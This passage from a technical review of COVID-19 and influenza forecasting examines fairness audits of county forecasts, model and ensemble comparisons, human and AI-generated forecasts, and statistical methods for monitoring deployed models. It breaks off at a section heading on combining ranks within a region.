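Dividing the loss by population does not remove the effect of incidence, and the regression adjusts for the state and the national phase of the pandemic but not for how many cases a county had. If heavily Hispanic counties reported 22% more cases per resident than others in their state, forecasts of the same relative quality would produce the whole gap for a 50-point difference. The figure would be about 25% if scores grow slightly more slowly than cases, as Bosse and colleagues found in Europe. A difference of that size is plausible. Tsai, Arik and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in pandemic forecasting*, note that Black, Hispanic and Indigenous communities had much higher rates of COVID-19 than others. They argue that larger errors should not count as unfair if they arise only because a model is predicting larger numbers.

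The main argument for scoring on the raw scale is that absolute errors are what matter for planning. Loss per resident is a reasonable measure of where people faced the biggest surprises, but it can't show whether the models represented some communities less well than others.

The results by phase also suggest that incidence plays a large role. The researchers divided the period into seven phases based on national peaks and troughs in cases. The table shows the multipliers on the square-root loss. Those for racial and ethnic shares again refer to a change from 0 to 100%.

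| Phase | Hispanic share | Black share | Asian share | Outside metropolitan areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (from July 2020) | 2.018 | 2.130 | 0.137 | 1.116 |
| 1 | 1.366 | 0.933 | 0.287 | 1.113 |
| 2 | 1.108 | 0.837 | 1.201 | 0.958 |
| 3 | 1.156 | 1.152 | 0.111 | 1.124 |
| 4 | 0.918 | 0.575 | 0.864 | 1.021 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.799 | 4.871 | 0.915 |
| 6 | 1.120 | 1.127 | 0.447 | 1.120 |

The paper's statement that errors for Asian communities were 387% higher in phase 5 comes from the figure 4.871. A realistic difference of 5 percentage points corresponds to about 17% more loss in phase 5 and about 20% less in phase 3.

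The gaps between groups change direction from one phase to the next, as one would expect if waves reached different regions at different times. A lasting weakness in the forecasts for a group should instead produce a fairly steady gap. Tsai and colleagues note that in June 2020, falling cases in New York hid exponential growth in Florida and Arizona, two states with large Hispanic populations. The regression gives each state a single constant for all 27 months, so it can't adjust for a state that had unusually many cases in one phase and few in the next. Some of that variation will show up in the multipliers for the groups that live there.

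The researchers suggest limited testing, uneven reporting, and scarce training data as other reasons for the large early gaps. Their regression can't separate the effects of these factors from the effect of where the waves hit.

### Did the models do worse than a naive forecast?

In the audit, the researchers also estimated the gaps separately for each kind of model, including naive baselines. These estimates are a better test of whether the models themselves were at fault, although the researchers do not use them this way.

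| Kind of model | Hispanic share | Black share | Asian share | Outside metropolitan areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 1.281 | 1.021 | 0.757 | 1.049 |
| Compartmental | 1.235 | 1.009 | 0.463 | 1.066 |
| Statistical | 1.213 | 0.959 | 0.432 | 1.097 |
| Deep learning | 1.193 | 0.910 | 0.717 | 1.044 |
| Ensemble | 1.183 | 0.950 | 0.571 | 1.053 |

(For compartmental models and the Hispanic share, the paper's text gives a gap of 30.7%, but its table gives the 23.5% used here.)

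The baselines, which repeat the latest case count, had the largest gap in error between counties with more and fewer Hispanic residents. They use no mobility data or assumptions about behavior, so their errors were probably larger in counties with more Hispanic residents because cases there were more numerous or changed faster. Relative to the baselines, every other kind of model did slightly better as the Hispanic share rose. When that share was 50 percentage points higher, the ensembles' loss relative to the baselines' was about 8% lower.

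This is evidence that the models did not add to the disadvantage of Hispanic communities, but it is only suggestive because the different kinds of model did not all cover the same weeks and counties. In less urban counties, however, all kinds except deep learning did worse relative to the baselines than in more urban ones. This agrees with the finding by Lopez and colleagues that most models have a higher relative WIS in smaller places.

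### Horizon and mobility data

Most of the gaps shrink for forecasts made further ahead. Between one and four weeks ahead, the multiplier for the Hispanic share falls from 1.298 to 1.168, and the multiplier for counties outside metropolitan areas falls from 1.133 to 1.020. The multiplier for the Asian share rises from 0.228 to 0.799, and the one for the Black share rises from 0.937 to exactly 1.

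The researchers think that biased case data cause the gaps, and that at longer horizons the general difficulty of forecasting outweighs the bias. But any extra error that stays the same at every horizon would also make the percentage gap shrink at longer horizons. Suppose chance and late reports add 10 points of loss in a rural county, both one week and four weeks ahead. If the loss in a city is 50 at one week and 100 at four weeks, the rural county's loss is 20% higher than the city's at one week and 10% higher at four.

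Gaps were also generally smaller for models that used mobility data. The Hispanic multiplier was 1.185 for these models and 1.312 for those without, and the multiplier for counties outside metropolitan areas was 1.058 with mobility data and 1.088 without. The Black multiplier was 0.949 with mobility data, a small advantage, and 1.068 without it, a small disadvantage. The researchers conclude that mobility data can help reduce disparities. This would be surprising, since they also point out that phone records underrepresent Black and older people. The models compared also came from different teams and differed in many other ways.

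### Counties are not people

A county forecast has a single error that covers all residents, Hispanic and White alike, so it can't show how accurate the forecast was for each group, although the paper's summary describes errors as higher "for Hispanic populations". Errors for different groups can even cancel out. If a county reports the 1,000 cases that a model predicted, there may have been 300 more among Hispanic residents than past patterns suggested and 300 fewer among everyone else.

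Hispanic counties may also differ from others in ways that affect forecasts more than ethnicity does. Tsai and colleagues cite a study of Massachusetts in which case rates were closely associated with the Hispanic share of a community, but similarly associated with the shares of immigrants and food-service workers and with household size. The audit controls for none of these, and its stated limitations include not considering socioeconomic status or access to healthcare. If crowded housing makes outbreaks grow faster, and therefore harder to forecast, the regression will attribute some of that effect to the Hispanic share.

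Smaller areas would help because their populations are more uniform. But Tsai and colleagues explain that most states did not publish cases below the county level. Smaller areas also have noisier counts and more imported infections.

The audit team also built a public dashboard that compares counties for each model. It labels every county by its largest group and divides the average loss in mostly Hispanic counties by the average loss in mostly White ones. Most of these ratios are above 1. A model from Iowa State University has a median ratio of 1.588, with values from 1.172 to 4.772 depending on the phase and horizon. Another model, VAR_3streams, has a median of 1.280 and a range of only 1.228 to 1.334. The researchers suggest that VAR_3streams might therefore be the better choice.

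These figures don't show that. The ratios are not adjusted for state, case numbers or any other factor. The first model also made about 26 forecasts per county and the second about 17, so their forecasts did not cover the same weeks. And a low ratio doesn't mean a model is accurate, since a model that is equally inaccurate everywhere has a ratio of 1.

### How certain are the coefficients?

The audit's regression treats its 1,526,869 rows as independent, which makes the results look extremely precise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the Hispanic multiplier runs only from 1.209 to 1.223.

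The rows are far from independent. There are about 500 for each county, and a county's Hispanic share is the same in all of them. When a wave surprises forecasters, dozens of models miss in the same county in the same week. To see how much this matters, suppose that each county has $m$ rows and that the unexplained errors of any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$. For a variable that doesn't change within a county, the true standard error is larger than the reported one by a factor of roughly

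$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 500 rows and a modest correlation of 0.1, the factor is about 7. The z-value, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error, then drops from 64 to about 9 for the Hispanic share and from 60 to about 8.5 for counties outside metropolitan areas, so both would remain clearly significant. For the Black share it drops from −6.9 to about −1, which is no evidence of a difference.

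Even these values are too optimistic, because neighbouring counties have similar epidemics and populations. A better analysis would allow for correlation within and between counties. In their study of epidemic phases, Lopez and colleagues used generalized estimating equations, a method for correlated repeated measurements. The direction of the Hispanic and rural gaps would probably stay the same in a better analysis, but their size is much less certain than the audit's intervals imply.

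### When the case counts are wrong

The audit scored forecasts against reported cases, so its results depend on who could get a test. According to Tsai and colleagues, Black and Hispanic communities had much less access to testing than White communities throughout the pandemic. The audit team cites evidence that rural areas also tested less and so detected fewer cases.

Unequal testing can distort the measured error in either direction. Suppose two counties of equal size each have 1,000 infections a week. The first detects half and reports 500 cases, while the second detects a fifth and reports 200.

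- Forecasts of 500 and 200 cases are both perfect by the audit's measure. Yet officials who rely on them would send the second county less than half as much help for the same number of infections.
- If both forecasts are 20% too high, they are off by 100 cases and by 40. The second county's forecast looks two and a half times as good, only because so many infections there go uncounted.
- If the second county starts to detect 40% of infections, its reported cases double, and a forecast of 200 looks terrible although the epidemic has not changed.

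Low testing may therefore have hidden part of the gap for Hispanic counties, and sudden changes in testing may have created part of it. The audit can't show which effect was larger.

Tsai and colleagues warn that undercounts can also reinforce themselves. A community with few tests appears to have few cases, so a model predicts few cases. If officials then send tests and staff elsewhere, the community's next count will fall even further below its actual number of infections, though each forecast could still score well against the reported counts.

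One possible remedy is to correct the case counts first. Researchers have tried to do this by estimating true case numbers from more reliable measures, such as deaths, hospitalizations and the share of tests that are positive. *Assessing the Impact of Case Correction Methods on the Fairness of COVID-19* (2024) tested two such methods and found that one of them narrowed the difference in model performance between majority-White and majority-minority counties. How fair a model appears can therefore depend on which estimate of true case numbers it is compared with.

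Missing data on race are a separate problem. Authorities recorded race inconsistently, and medical staff sometimes filled it in without asking the patient. The audit team suggests that missing entries could distort case totals, because analysts often exclude incomplete records. That seems unlikely to affect county totals much, since they normally include cases with no recorded race. The main harm is that nobody could compare forecasts with outcomes for each racial group.

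Even where race was recorded, the data could be misleading. According to a CDC estimate cited in the audit, death certificates misclassify race often enough that the statistics for Native Americans miss 33% of the group's COVID-19 deaths, compared with 3% for Hispanic people. If 150 Native Americans die of COVID-19 and the statistics show only 100, a correct forecast of 150 deaths looks 50% too high.

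### Where else unfairness can enter

Biased counts are one example of the more general problem of choosing what to predict. Tsai and colleagues describe an algorithm in ordinary healthcare that used past spending to estimate who needed follow-up care. Because the health system had spent less on some groups than their illnesses required, the algorithm underestimated their needs. Forecasts of reported cases can go wrong in the same way if officials treat them as forecasts of infections.

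A model's inputs can also make it unfair. Race may improve predictions because it stands in for other circumstances, such as having a job that can't be done from home. When those circumstances change, a model that relies on race will be wrong. Tsai and colleagues advise modellers to train a model with and without each doubtful variable. If the variable makes a difference, they advise keeping it only if research supports the link. They left race and gender out of their own model but recommend using both to check its errors.

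A third source is specific to compartmental models, which assume that everyone in a compartment mixes in the same way. But factory workers kept going to work while many office workers stayed at home. If a wave starts among factory workers, it may spread faster than the county's average behaviour suggests, and the forecast will be too low.

### What Google checked

*Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (Arık, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a model developed by Google researchers for US states and counties. They list performance differences between subgroups as a possible limitation, because absolute errors tend to be larger where there are more cases and COVID-19 affected some groups more than others. They say they did not see the model worsen existing differences in case counts, for example between racial and ethnic groups, but readers cannot check this because the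 paper doesn't report errors by subgroup. The paper also compares the model with others on deaths, not cases.

The model was designed partly to account for undercounting. It had separate compartments for detected and undetected infections, and its training gave more weight to deaths because they are counted more reliably. However, only the state version used the total number of tests. The training also gave no extra weight to places with few cases, so places with many cases dominated what the model learned. Arık and colleagues consider this often desirable, but it is a reason to check forecasts for small communities separately.

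Tsai and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later described such a check for the version that Google developed with Harvard. They sorted counties into four equal groups by income, and did the same for age, gender, race and population density. They compared the model's percentage errors between the groups and found "no major concerns".

This doesn't necessarily contradict the audit, which included the Google-Harvard model as one of its 36. The average county is 9.9% Hispanic, so the most Hispanic quarter of counties can average at most about 40%. Under the audit's multiplier, a quarter at 40% would have only about 17% more loss than a quarter with no Hispanic residents, and the true difference between the quarters must be smaller. Someone looking for major problems in a single model could easily miss a difference that small or consider it minor.

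The two studies also divided the errors by different quantities. The audit used population, while Tsai and colleagues used the county's cumulative deaths, because they considered deaths the least likely figure to be badly undercounted. If one county has twice as many cases and deaths per resident as another, and the forecasts are equally good in relative terms, its error is twice as large per resident but the same per death. Dividing by deaths therefore removes much of the effect of incidence, but it can also make forecasts look better than they are where more people die. If two counties have the same cases and forecast errors, but twice as many people die in one because its hospitals are worse, that county's error per death will be half as large.

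## Does the kind of model change when and where forecasts fail?

The kind of model made less difference than one might expect. Compartmental, statistical, machine-learning and human forecasts all missed sharp turns in COVID-19 cases, and models of the same kind ranked both high and low. Combined forecasts were more reliable, but they also failed when most of the forecasts in them made the same mistake. AI systems have recently done very well at forecasting hospital admissions for COVID-19 and influenza, but nobody has yet shown that they would have predicted the turns in cases that the models of 2020 and 2021 missed.

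### Which US teams beat the baseline?

In the evaluation by Lopez and colleagues, seven of 22 models beat the baseline in states and territories, and six of those seven also beat it nationally. These six used very different methods. One was the Hub's own ensemble, and another, LNQ-ens1, was an ensemble of three machine-learning models. The other four were a compartmental model from Columbia University, a growth-rate model from Los Alamos, a deep-learning model from Microsoft, and SIkJalpha, which later forecast each variant separately.

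Similar methods also did worse. Columbia's model was one of three that assumed people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. The other two were also compartmental, but neither is among the six. The two remaining ensembles in the evaluation, including the Hub's own weighted ensemble, are not among the six either.

LNQ-ens1 had the best record by most measures. It was the only model whose 95% intervals had at least 90% coverage at every level. It was also the only one besides the Hub's ensemble to match or beat the baseline in every state. But its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, just before the Delta wave.

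Relative WIS compares models only on shared forecasts, so LNQ-ens1 did not gain merely by missing weeks that were hard for everyone. It could still gain by missing weeks in which it would have done worse than the baseline. Suppose models A and B both have 20% less error than the baseline until June 2021. A's team then stops, while B continues through Delta and Omicron with 30% more error than the baseline. If the baseline's total error is the same in both periods, B has 5% more error than the baseline overall. With only A, B and the baseline in the comparison, relative WIS is 0.88 for A and 0.96 for B. A ranks higher only because its team stopped early, and B scores better than the baseline despite having more error overall.

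LNQ-ens1 did forecast through the winter wave of 2020–21, so its record does not come only from quiet months.

### Why the comparison can't show what worked

LNQ-ens1 drew on several datasets and other models, and its team set the weights of its three parts by hand every week, based on the previous week's results. Any of these could explain its success, but Lopez and colleagues could not tell which one did. Other ensembles in the same evaluation scored worse.

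The same problem affects every comparison between the teams. Of the 26 models, 12 used demographic data and seven used hospitalization data. Together with mobility data and assumptions about behaviour, these make four yes-or-no features that can combine in 16 ways, so there are fewer than two models per combination on average, even before considering the type of model. Teams also changed their methods during the study. If models with hospitalization data had scored better, the reason could have been the data, or that more experienced teams were more likely to use such data.

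Lopez and colleagues recommend ablation, which means removing one feature from a model, rerunning it on the same data, and measuring how much worse its forecasts get. McDonald and colleagues did roughly the reverse by adding early signals to a simple model one at a time. For most of the Hub's models, nobody has published such a test.

Influenza forecasts cover many more seasons, and *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model consistently outperformed the others there either. Statistical models generally did better when teams forecast visits to doctors for influenza-like illness, but not in later seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found statistical models, ensembles and mechanistic models, which simulate how infections spread, among both the better and the worse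 forecasters of admissions.

### Can people do better than models?

People can use information that is hard to put into a model, such as a lockdown announced that morning. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, tested whether this improves forecasts. Over 21 weeks from October 2020, volunteers viewed past data on a web page and forecast national cases and deaths in the two countries, choosing a median and a range of uncertainty. The researchers averaged these answers into a crowd forecast.

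They compared the crowd with two simple epidemiological models and with an ensemble of the other models submitted to the German and Polish Forecast Hub, which included about five models on average. The renewal model estimated how many people each infected person was infecting and assumed this number would stay constant. The convolution model, used only for deaths, assumed that a certain share of reported cases would lead to death after a delay. The table shows each method's WIS for forecasts two weeks ahead, divided by the ensemble's.

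| Method | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 1 | 1 |
| Crowd forecast | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | not used | 1.22 |

The crowd did better than the ensemble on cases but worse on deaths. This is likely because models are better at calculating deaths from cases already reported, while general knowledge is more useful for forecasting cases.

Human forecasters did not foresee the turning points. When German cases stopped rising in November 2020, the crowd of volunteers, the renewal model and the ensemble all overshot. The statistical model of German districts that De Nicola and colleagues tested on the same wave also overshot. The renewal model overshot most, because it extended the recent exponential growth. Once the trend had changed, the crowd adapted fastest and the ensemble slowest. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may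 have taken into account the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and the stricter testing criteria introduced on 11 November, but did not ask the volunteers about this.

The volunteers were also far too confident. Their 90% intervals contained only 55% of the case counts two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. Their WIS was still good because their medians were closer to the outcome.

It is hard to know how far this result generalizes. Although 32 people took part, a typical forecast combined the answers of only six, and most volunteers dropped out after one week. Only two people, both study authors, took part every week. The comparison also covers only one winter in two countries. Still, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* cites another study with a similar pattern, in which people predicted COVID-19 cases about as well as an ensemble of models but did worse on deaths.

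### Why combining forecasts helps

Every model's error has a part that it shares with the others and a part of its own. All models may miss a new variant, for example, while only one has a bug in its code. Let $\sigma_c$ be the typical size of the shared part and $\sigma_u$ the typical size of the individual part. If the individual parts are independent, the average of $M$ models has a typical error of

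$$\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{M}}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_c$ is 0.3 and $\sigma_u$ is 0.4 on the logarithmic scale. A single model then has a typical error of 0.50. Combining four models reduces it to 0.36, but combining sixteen only reduces it to 0.32, and no number of models can bring it below 0.30. A median behaves similarly, though the individual errors cancel a little more slowly.

Most models in the US ensemble extended recent trends, so most of them were wrong in the same direction at the same time. This is why the ensemble could be among the best forecasters over the whole period and still fail at the start of every big wave.

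Using the median protects the ensemble against one absurd forecast, but it can also make the ensemble miss a correct warning from a single model. Ray and colleagues report that in July 2021, only one model in the US Hub, Karlen-pypm, predicted rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave. If four models predict 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 cases and a fifth predicts 3,000, the median is 1,200, and it would still be 1,200 if the fifth predicted 30,000. The mean would rise, but by the same amount whether the high forecast was a correct warning or the result of a software error.

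When Ray and colleagues compared the mean and the median on real forecasts, the median usually had the better score, often by a large margin. But its quantiles were generally lower than the mean's. This made its calibration worse for cases, where forecasts already tended to be too low.

A median ensemble also does little to correct its members' overconfidence. If three models have 95% intervals of 800 to 1,200, 1,300 to 1,700 and 1,800 to 2,200, taking the median of the lower limits and the median of the upper limits gives 1,300 to 1,700. This interval is as narrow as each model's, even though the three models' intervals don't overlap. Treating the models as equally likely to be right would instead give a 95% interval of about 850 to 2,150, assuming each forecast is bell-shaped. In the US Hub, the ensemble's 95% intervals tended to rank near the middle of its members' in width, so the ensemble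 was overconfident when most of its members were.

Ensembles don't always beat single models, even on average. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, thirteen teams forecast cases and deaths in late 2020. Ensembles did well, especially on coverage, but did not clearly beat the best single models. Schienle reports that an ensemble for respiratory infections in Germany in 2024–25 was among the best methods but did not consistently outperform individual models. Still, with an ensemble, users don't have to guess in advance which single model will be best.

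### More models or better models?

Adding models to an ensemble helps, especially when it has only a few. Choosing models by their past performance gave no particular advantage when Becker and colleagues tested it on the European Hub's forecasts in *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (November 2026). They therefore advise Forecast Hub organizers to focus more on getting a moderate number of teams to take part than on improving or selecting individual models.

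They also found that the diversity of the models had no clear effect on the ensemble. This is surprising, because combining models helps most when their errors differ. One possible explanation is that models using different methods can still make similar errors. For example, a compartmental model and a neural network trained on the same case counts can both fail to predict the same change in trend.

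Adding a different kind of model to an ensemble can sometimes help, even if that model is weak on its own. Bosse and colleagues' convolution model forecast deaths less accurately than the German and Polish ensemble, but adding it retrospectively improved the ensemble at every horizon. A model that forecasts too low can improve a median that is too high, as long as it doesn't pull the median down too far. The ensemble had only about five other models, so one addition could easily shift its median. The effect would probably be smaller in the larger US Hub.

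### Should better models count for more?

It seems wasteful to give a model with a poor record the same say as one with a good record. The Hub's weighted ensemble of ten models, as Ray and colleagues describe it, instead gives model $m$ the weight

$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta\,\text{rWIS}_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{-\theta\,\text{rWIS}_{m'}}},$$

where $\text{rWIS}_m$ is the model's relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks. If $\theta$ is zero, all models count equally, and the larger it is, the more the best models dominate. Every week, the researchers chose the $\theta$ that would have given the ensemble the lowest error over those 12 weeks.

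If three models have relative WIS of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, a $\theta$ of 5 gives them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The weighted median is the value at which the combined weight reaches one half. Since the first model has more than half the weight, the median is that model's forecast, apart from some smoothing in the software, and the ensemble no longer protects against that model's failure.

Weighted ensembles beat the unweighted median for both cases and deaths from July 2020 to April 2021, while Ray and colleagues were developing the method. They then tested it, without further changes, on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The weighted ensembles were still better for deaths but much worse for cases, with an average WIS in the states about 2,400 cases higher than that of the unweighted median.

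Two events help explain the reversal. In both, the ensemble gave a successful model more weight just before its forecasts went wrong. LNQ-ens1 had received a high weight for months, and when its team stopped submitting forecasts, much of that weight went to Karlen-pypm. Karlen-pypm had the best scores in the Hub when the Delta wave began, but it kept predicting growth as the wave declined, and within a few weeks its scores were the worst. In the Omicron wave, a Johns Hopkins model called Bucky was one of the few to predict the rise, but it then overshot near the peak.

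Some delay is unavoidable, because nobody can fully score a four-week forecast until four weeks have passed. In a fast wave, growth can turn into decline in that time. The weights therefore favored the models that had predicted the rise correctly, which made overshooting at the peak worse. Ray and colleagues also calculated the best possible weights for each week after the outcomes were known. These changed so much from week to week that past weights were a poor guide to future ones.

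A few models consistently forecast deaths well, and weighting gave them more influence in the ensemble. The Hub switched to a weighted ensemble for its death forecasts in November 2021, and in January 2022 it limited how much weight any one model could receive.

Weighting had also worked for influenza before the pandemic. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza* describes a weighted combination of 21 forecasting systems, tested on seven past seasons and one in real time. It did well enough that the CDC adopted the approach for the 2018–19 season. Several seasons of data include many rises, peaks and falls, but 12 weeks of COVID-19 data might include only a single rise, in which case a model that always predicts growth can look excellent.

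### Forecasting programs written by AI

Aygün and colleagues at Google built Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system that writes forecasting programs. A language model writes a program from a description of the task. The system runs the program on past data and calculates its score, here the WIS. It then chooses one of the programs written so far, usually one with a good score but sometimes one it has rarely tried to improve, and the language model rewrites it. For COVID-19, ERA repeated this 2,000 times in each search.

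ERA was tested on hospital admissions, not cases, in the 2024–25 season. It forecast weekly COVID-19 admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. For each part of the season, ERA selected the program that had done best over the previous six weeks and used it for the following weeks. The programs had data only on past admissions and each place's population.

ERA's average WIS was 26, against 29 for the Hub's ensemble, or about 10% less error. Large states dominate this average, but Aygün and colleagues also report that ERA had the lower error in a majority of the 52 places. That majority could be as few as 27, and the result does not show that ERA did better where the Hub's forecasts were worst.

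The whole test was retrospective. Aygün and colleagues tried to imitate real conditions by selecting each program only on earlier weeks, but they used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025, including any corrections made during the season. The Hub's teams had to work with the first published figures. When McDonald and colleagues gave their case models corrected data, the results looked up to 10% better than in real time, a difference as large as ERA's whole lead. The effect may well be smaller for admissions, but it could still account for much of that lead.

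The paper's abstract says that ERA produced 14 models that outperformed the CDC's ensemble. This claim depends on a separate, much smaller test that used forecasts from only three weeks in April 2025. The researchers had ERA recreate eight of the Hub's models, combine them in pairs and try some new ideas. With dozens of attempts and only three starting dates, a few could have beaten the ensemble by luck.

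ERA recreated the eight models from only their short public descriptions, and six of its versions scored better than the originals. Hindsight and corrected data may have helped here too. But if two programs that follow the same description can differ noticeably in accuracy, the details of how a team builds a model may matter as much as the kind of model it chooses. The hybrids that beat the ensemble often combined different approaches, such as a model of how infections spread and a statistical model of recent trends.

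The choice of language model also matters. On an influenza task, ERA reached a WIS of 93 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used for the COVID-19 test, and 73 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both scores come from the data that guided the search, so they show that the newer model is better at finding programs that fit past data, but not how much of that gain carries over to future weeks.

### The 2025–26 influenza season

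In a later live test, 34 teams sent the CDC weekly forecasts of influenza hospital admissions from November 2025 to May 2026. Forecasts that the CDC (2026) published in February include some from a Google model called FluEns. Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google's model had come first in the CDC's evaluation.

The CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) compared 39 models that had submitted at least 75% of the required forecasts. Its own ensemble ranked seventh and was one of only 12 models that consistently beat the baseline in every state. The other 27 failed to do so in at least one state.

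This result is stronger evidence for Google's approach than the COVID-19 test, because nobody could use corrected data or choose a method after seeing the outcome. But it covers only one season of influenza. Influenza returns every winter, so a model can learn from many earlier seasons, while people forecasting COVID-19 cases in 2020 had none to use.

Forecasts also failed in familiar ways. Admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the last week of December. The CDC's ensemble missed the steep rise just before the peak and the fall in mid-January, and both outcomes were outside its 95% interval. According to the evaluation, forecasts in general got worse when admissions changed rapidly. We can't tell whether Google's model avoided this from its first place over the whole season, because its lead could have come from the weeks around the peak or from being slightly better in all the others.

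### Asking a language model for the forecast

A language model can also make the forecast. PandemicLLM, for example, treats outbreak forecasting as a problem of reasoning about text. In principle, such a model could use a news report or a new rule as a person can. Makkuni and Joshi (2026), in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, tested a much simpler use. For each of 60 Pennsylvania counties, they gave a language model the county's name and its last eight weekly figures for COVID-19 patients in hospital, and asked for the next one. They then compared the answers with forecasts from standard methods.

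In a hybrid version, the language model first predicted next week's intensive-care beds, ventilator use and internet searches about loss of smell or taste. A regression then used these predictions and past hospital figures to forecast the number of patients. The table shows the average percentage error for counties with low, medium and high patient numbers.

| Method | Few | Medium | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
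| Repeat last week's figure | 23.8 | 22.7 | 17.9 |
| Exponential smoothing (extends the recent trend) | 26.5 | 22.5 | 15.5 |
| Language model alone | 25.4 | 22.6 | 19.6 |
| Regression with observed signals | 35.7 | 31.2 | 26.1 |
| Hybrid: regression with predicted signals | 31.2 | 24.9 | 18.8 |

The language model did about as well as the simplest methods, but not consistently better. The hybrid improved on the ordinary regression in all three groups. Makkuni and Joshi think the language model may have smoothed out noise in the signals, and they conclude that language models are most useful as part of such a hybrid. The results in the table are less favourable, since the hybrid did worse than repeating last week's figure in every group.

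A forecast that simply repeats the last figure is unusually hard to beat here because each figure is a 14-day average, and successive weekly figures share half their days. The language model may also have had an unfair advantage, because it could have learned about these waves from texts written after they happened.

Every method in the study had its largest percentage errors in the counties with the fewest patients, so the language model didn't change where forecasts were weakest. It didn't anticipate turning points either. Makkuni and Joshi checked whether changes in the forecasts came before or after changes in the actual numbers. In every county, the language model's forecasts best matched the actual numbers from one week earlier, as one would expect from a forecaster that mostly follows the latest figure.

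## How can a region where a model is failing be found while the model is in use?

Forecasters can compare each county's latest error with errors from a recent period, then search the map for groups of neighbouring counties whose errors have become unusually large. *The Lifecycle of a Statistical Model* (Ali, Cauchois and Duchi, 2021) presents a method for this and tries it on US county data from 2021. The regions it found look plausible, but the researchers did not measure how often it picks the wrong region on real case data. The method's guarantees also assume that counties are independent, which is far from true in an epidemic.

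A national average can hide a failure in a few places, so the search has to be local. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) makes the same point about medical AI, where local tests can detect a failure even when overall performance is stable.

### One control chart per place

The simplest way to monitor a model is a control chart, a tool from factory quality control. It plots a statistic over time with limits that mark its normal range, and a value outside the limits sets off an alarm. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend such charts for prediction models in hospitals, to separate the errors that even a sound model makes from errors that arise because something has changed.

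A common version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Let $r_t$ be the forecast error in week $t$ (reported cases minus forecast cases), rescaled so that it normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + r_t - k),$$

and the alarm goes off when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. A second sum does the same for negative errors. *Beta regression for time series analysis of bounded data* (2014), which applied such a chart to influenza in Canada, gives $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$ as the standard settings. If a state's errors run two standard deviations above normal, the sum grows by 1.5 a week and passes 4 in the third week. If they run only one standard deviation above normal, it passes 4 in the ninth week, when the wave may be over.

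A chart can also track prediction intervals. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a cumulative sum that tests whether events happen more often than forecast. To test whether the true odds are $\delta$ times those implied by the forecast probability $p$, the sum adds $\log\frac{\delta}{\delta p + 1 - p}$ for each event and $\log\frac{1}{\delta p + 1 - p}$ for each non-event. For example, a count should exceed the 0.975 quantile 2.5% of the time, so $p = 0.025$. With $\delta = 4$, each count above that quantile adds 1.31 and each count below it subtracts 0.07. Two counts above the quantile within a month therefore bring the sum to about 2.5, while the increase from a single one is gradually cancelled over the following months.

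Charts become much less useful when there are thousands of them. If errors are independent and normally distributed, a two-sided chart with the standard settings gives a false alarm about once every 168 weeks. That is tolerable for one state, but charts for 3,140 counties would produce about 19 false alarms a week. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) points out that separate charts limit the number of false alarms but not their share of all alarms. If the charts also flag two counties where the model is failing, about 90% of that week's alarms are false.

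### Ranking each new error among old ones

Ali and colleagues start with a calibration set, a collection of recent errors with known outcomes. Each error has a score $s$, which is higher when the forecast is worse. With $m$ calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$, the rank of a new score $s_{\text{new}}$ is

$$\pi = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \le s_{\text{new}}\}}{m+1}.$$

If there are 99 calibration errors and the new error is larger than 97 of them, its rank is 98/100, or 0.98. The researchers then subtract a random number between 0 and $1/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of calibration errors, so the rank can take any value between 0 and 1.

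If nothing has changed, the new error is as likely to land in one position among the old ones as in any other, so every rank is equally likely. One minus the rank is therefore a p-value, the probability of an error at least this large if nothing has changed. In the example it lies between 0.02 and 0.03. Statisticians call it a conformal p-value, after conformal inference, a set of methods that mostly use such ranks to build prediction intervals. (Ali and colleagues give the name to the rank itself, so in their notation high values are the suspicious ones.)

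This requires only that old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely when nothing has changed. Errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the score could be an absolute error or a WIS. Nor is it necessary to know how the model works, so the forecast could come from a neural network or a volunteer.

The method also works when an outcome is known only as a range. The score is then the smallest error the range allows. For example, if a model forecast 1,300 cases and late reports mean the final count could be anywhere from 1,000 to 1,200, the score is 100, provided the calibration errors were calculated in the same way. This might be useful for provisional case counts, though Ali and colleagues tested it only on product reviews.

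The ranks are only as reliable as the calibration set. If it comes from an unusually quiet week, ordinary errors will look alarming in the next one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) examines this problem for single data points. Standard conformal p-values limit false alarms on average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, but often not for the set the user has, unless that set is very large. The paper offers stricter p-values that limit false alarms for at least 90% of users in its simulations.

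### Combining the ranks within a region

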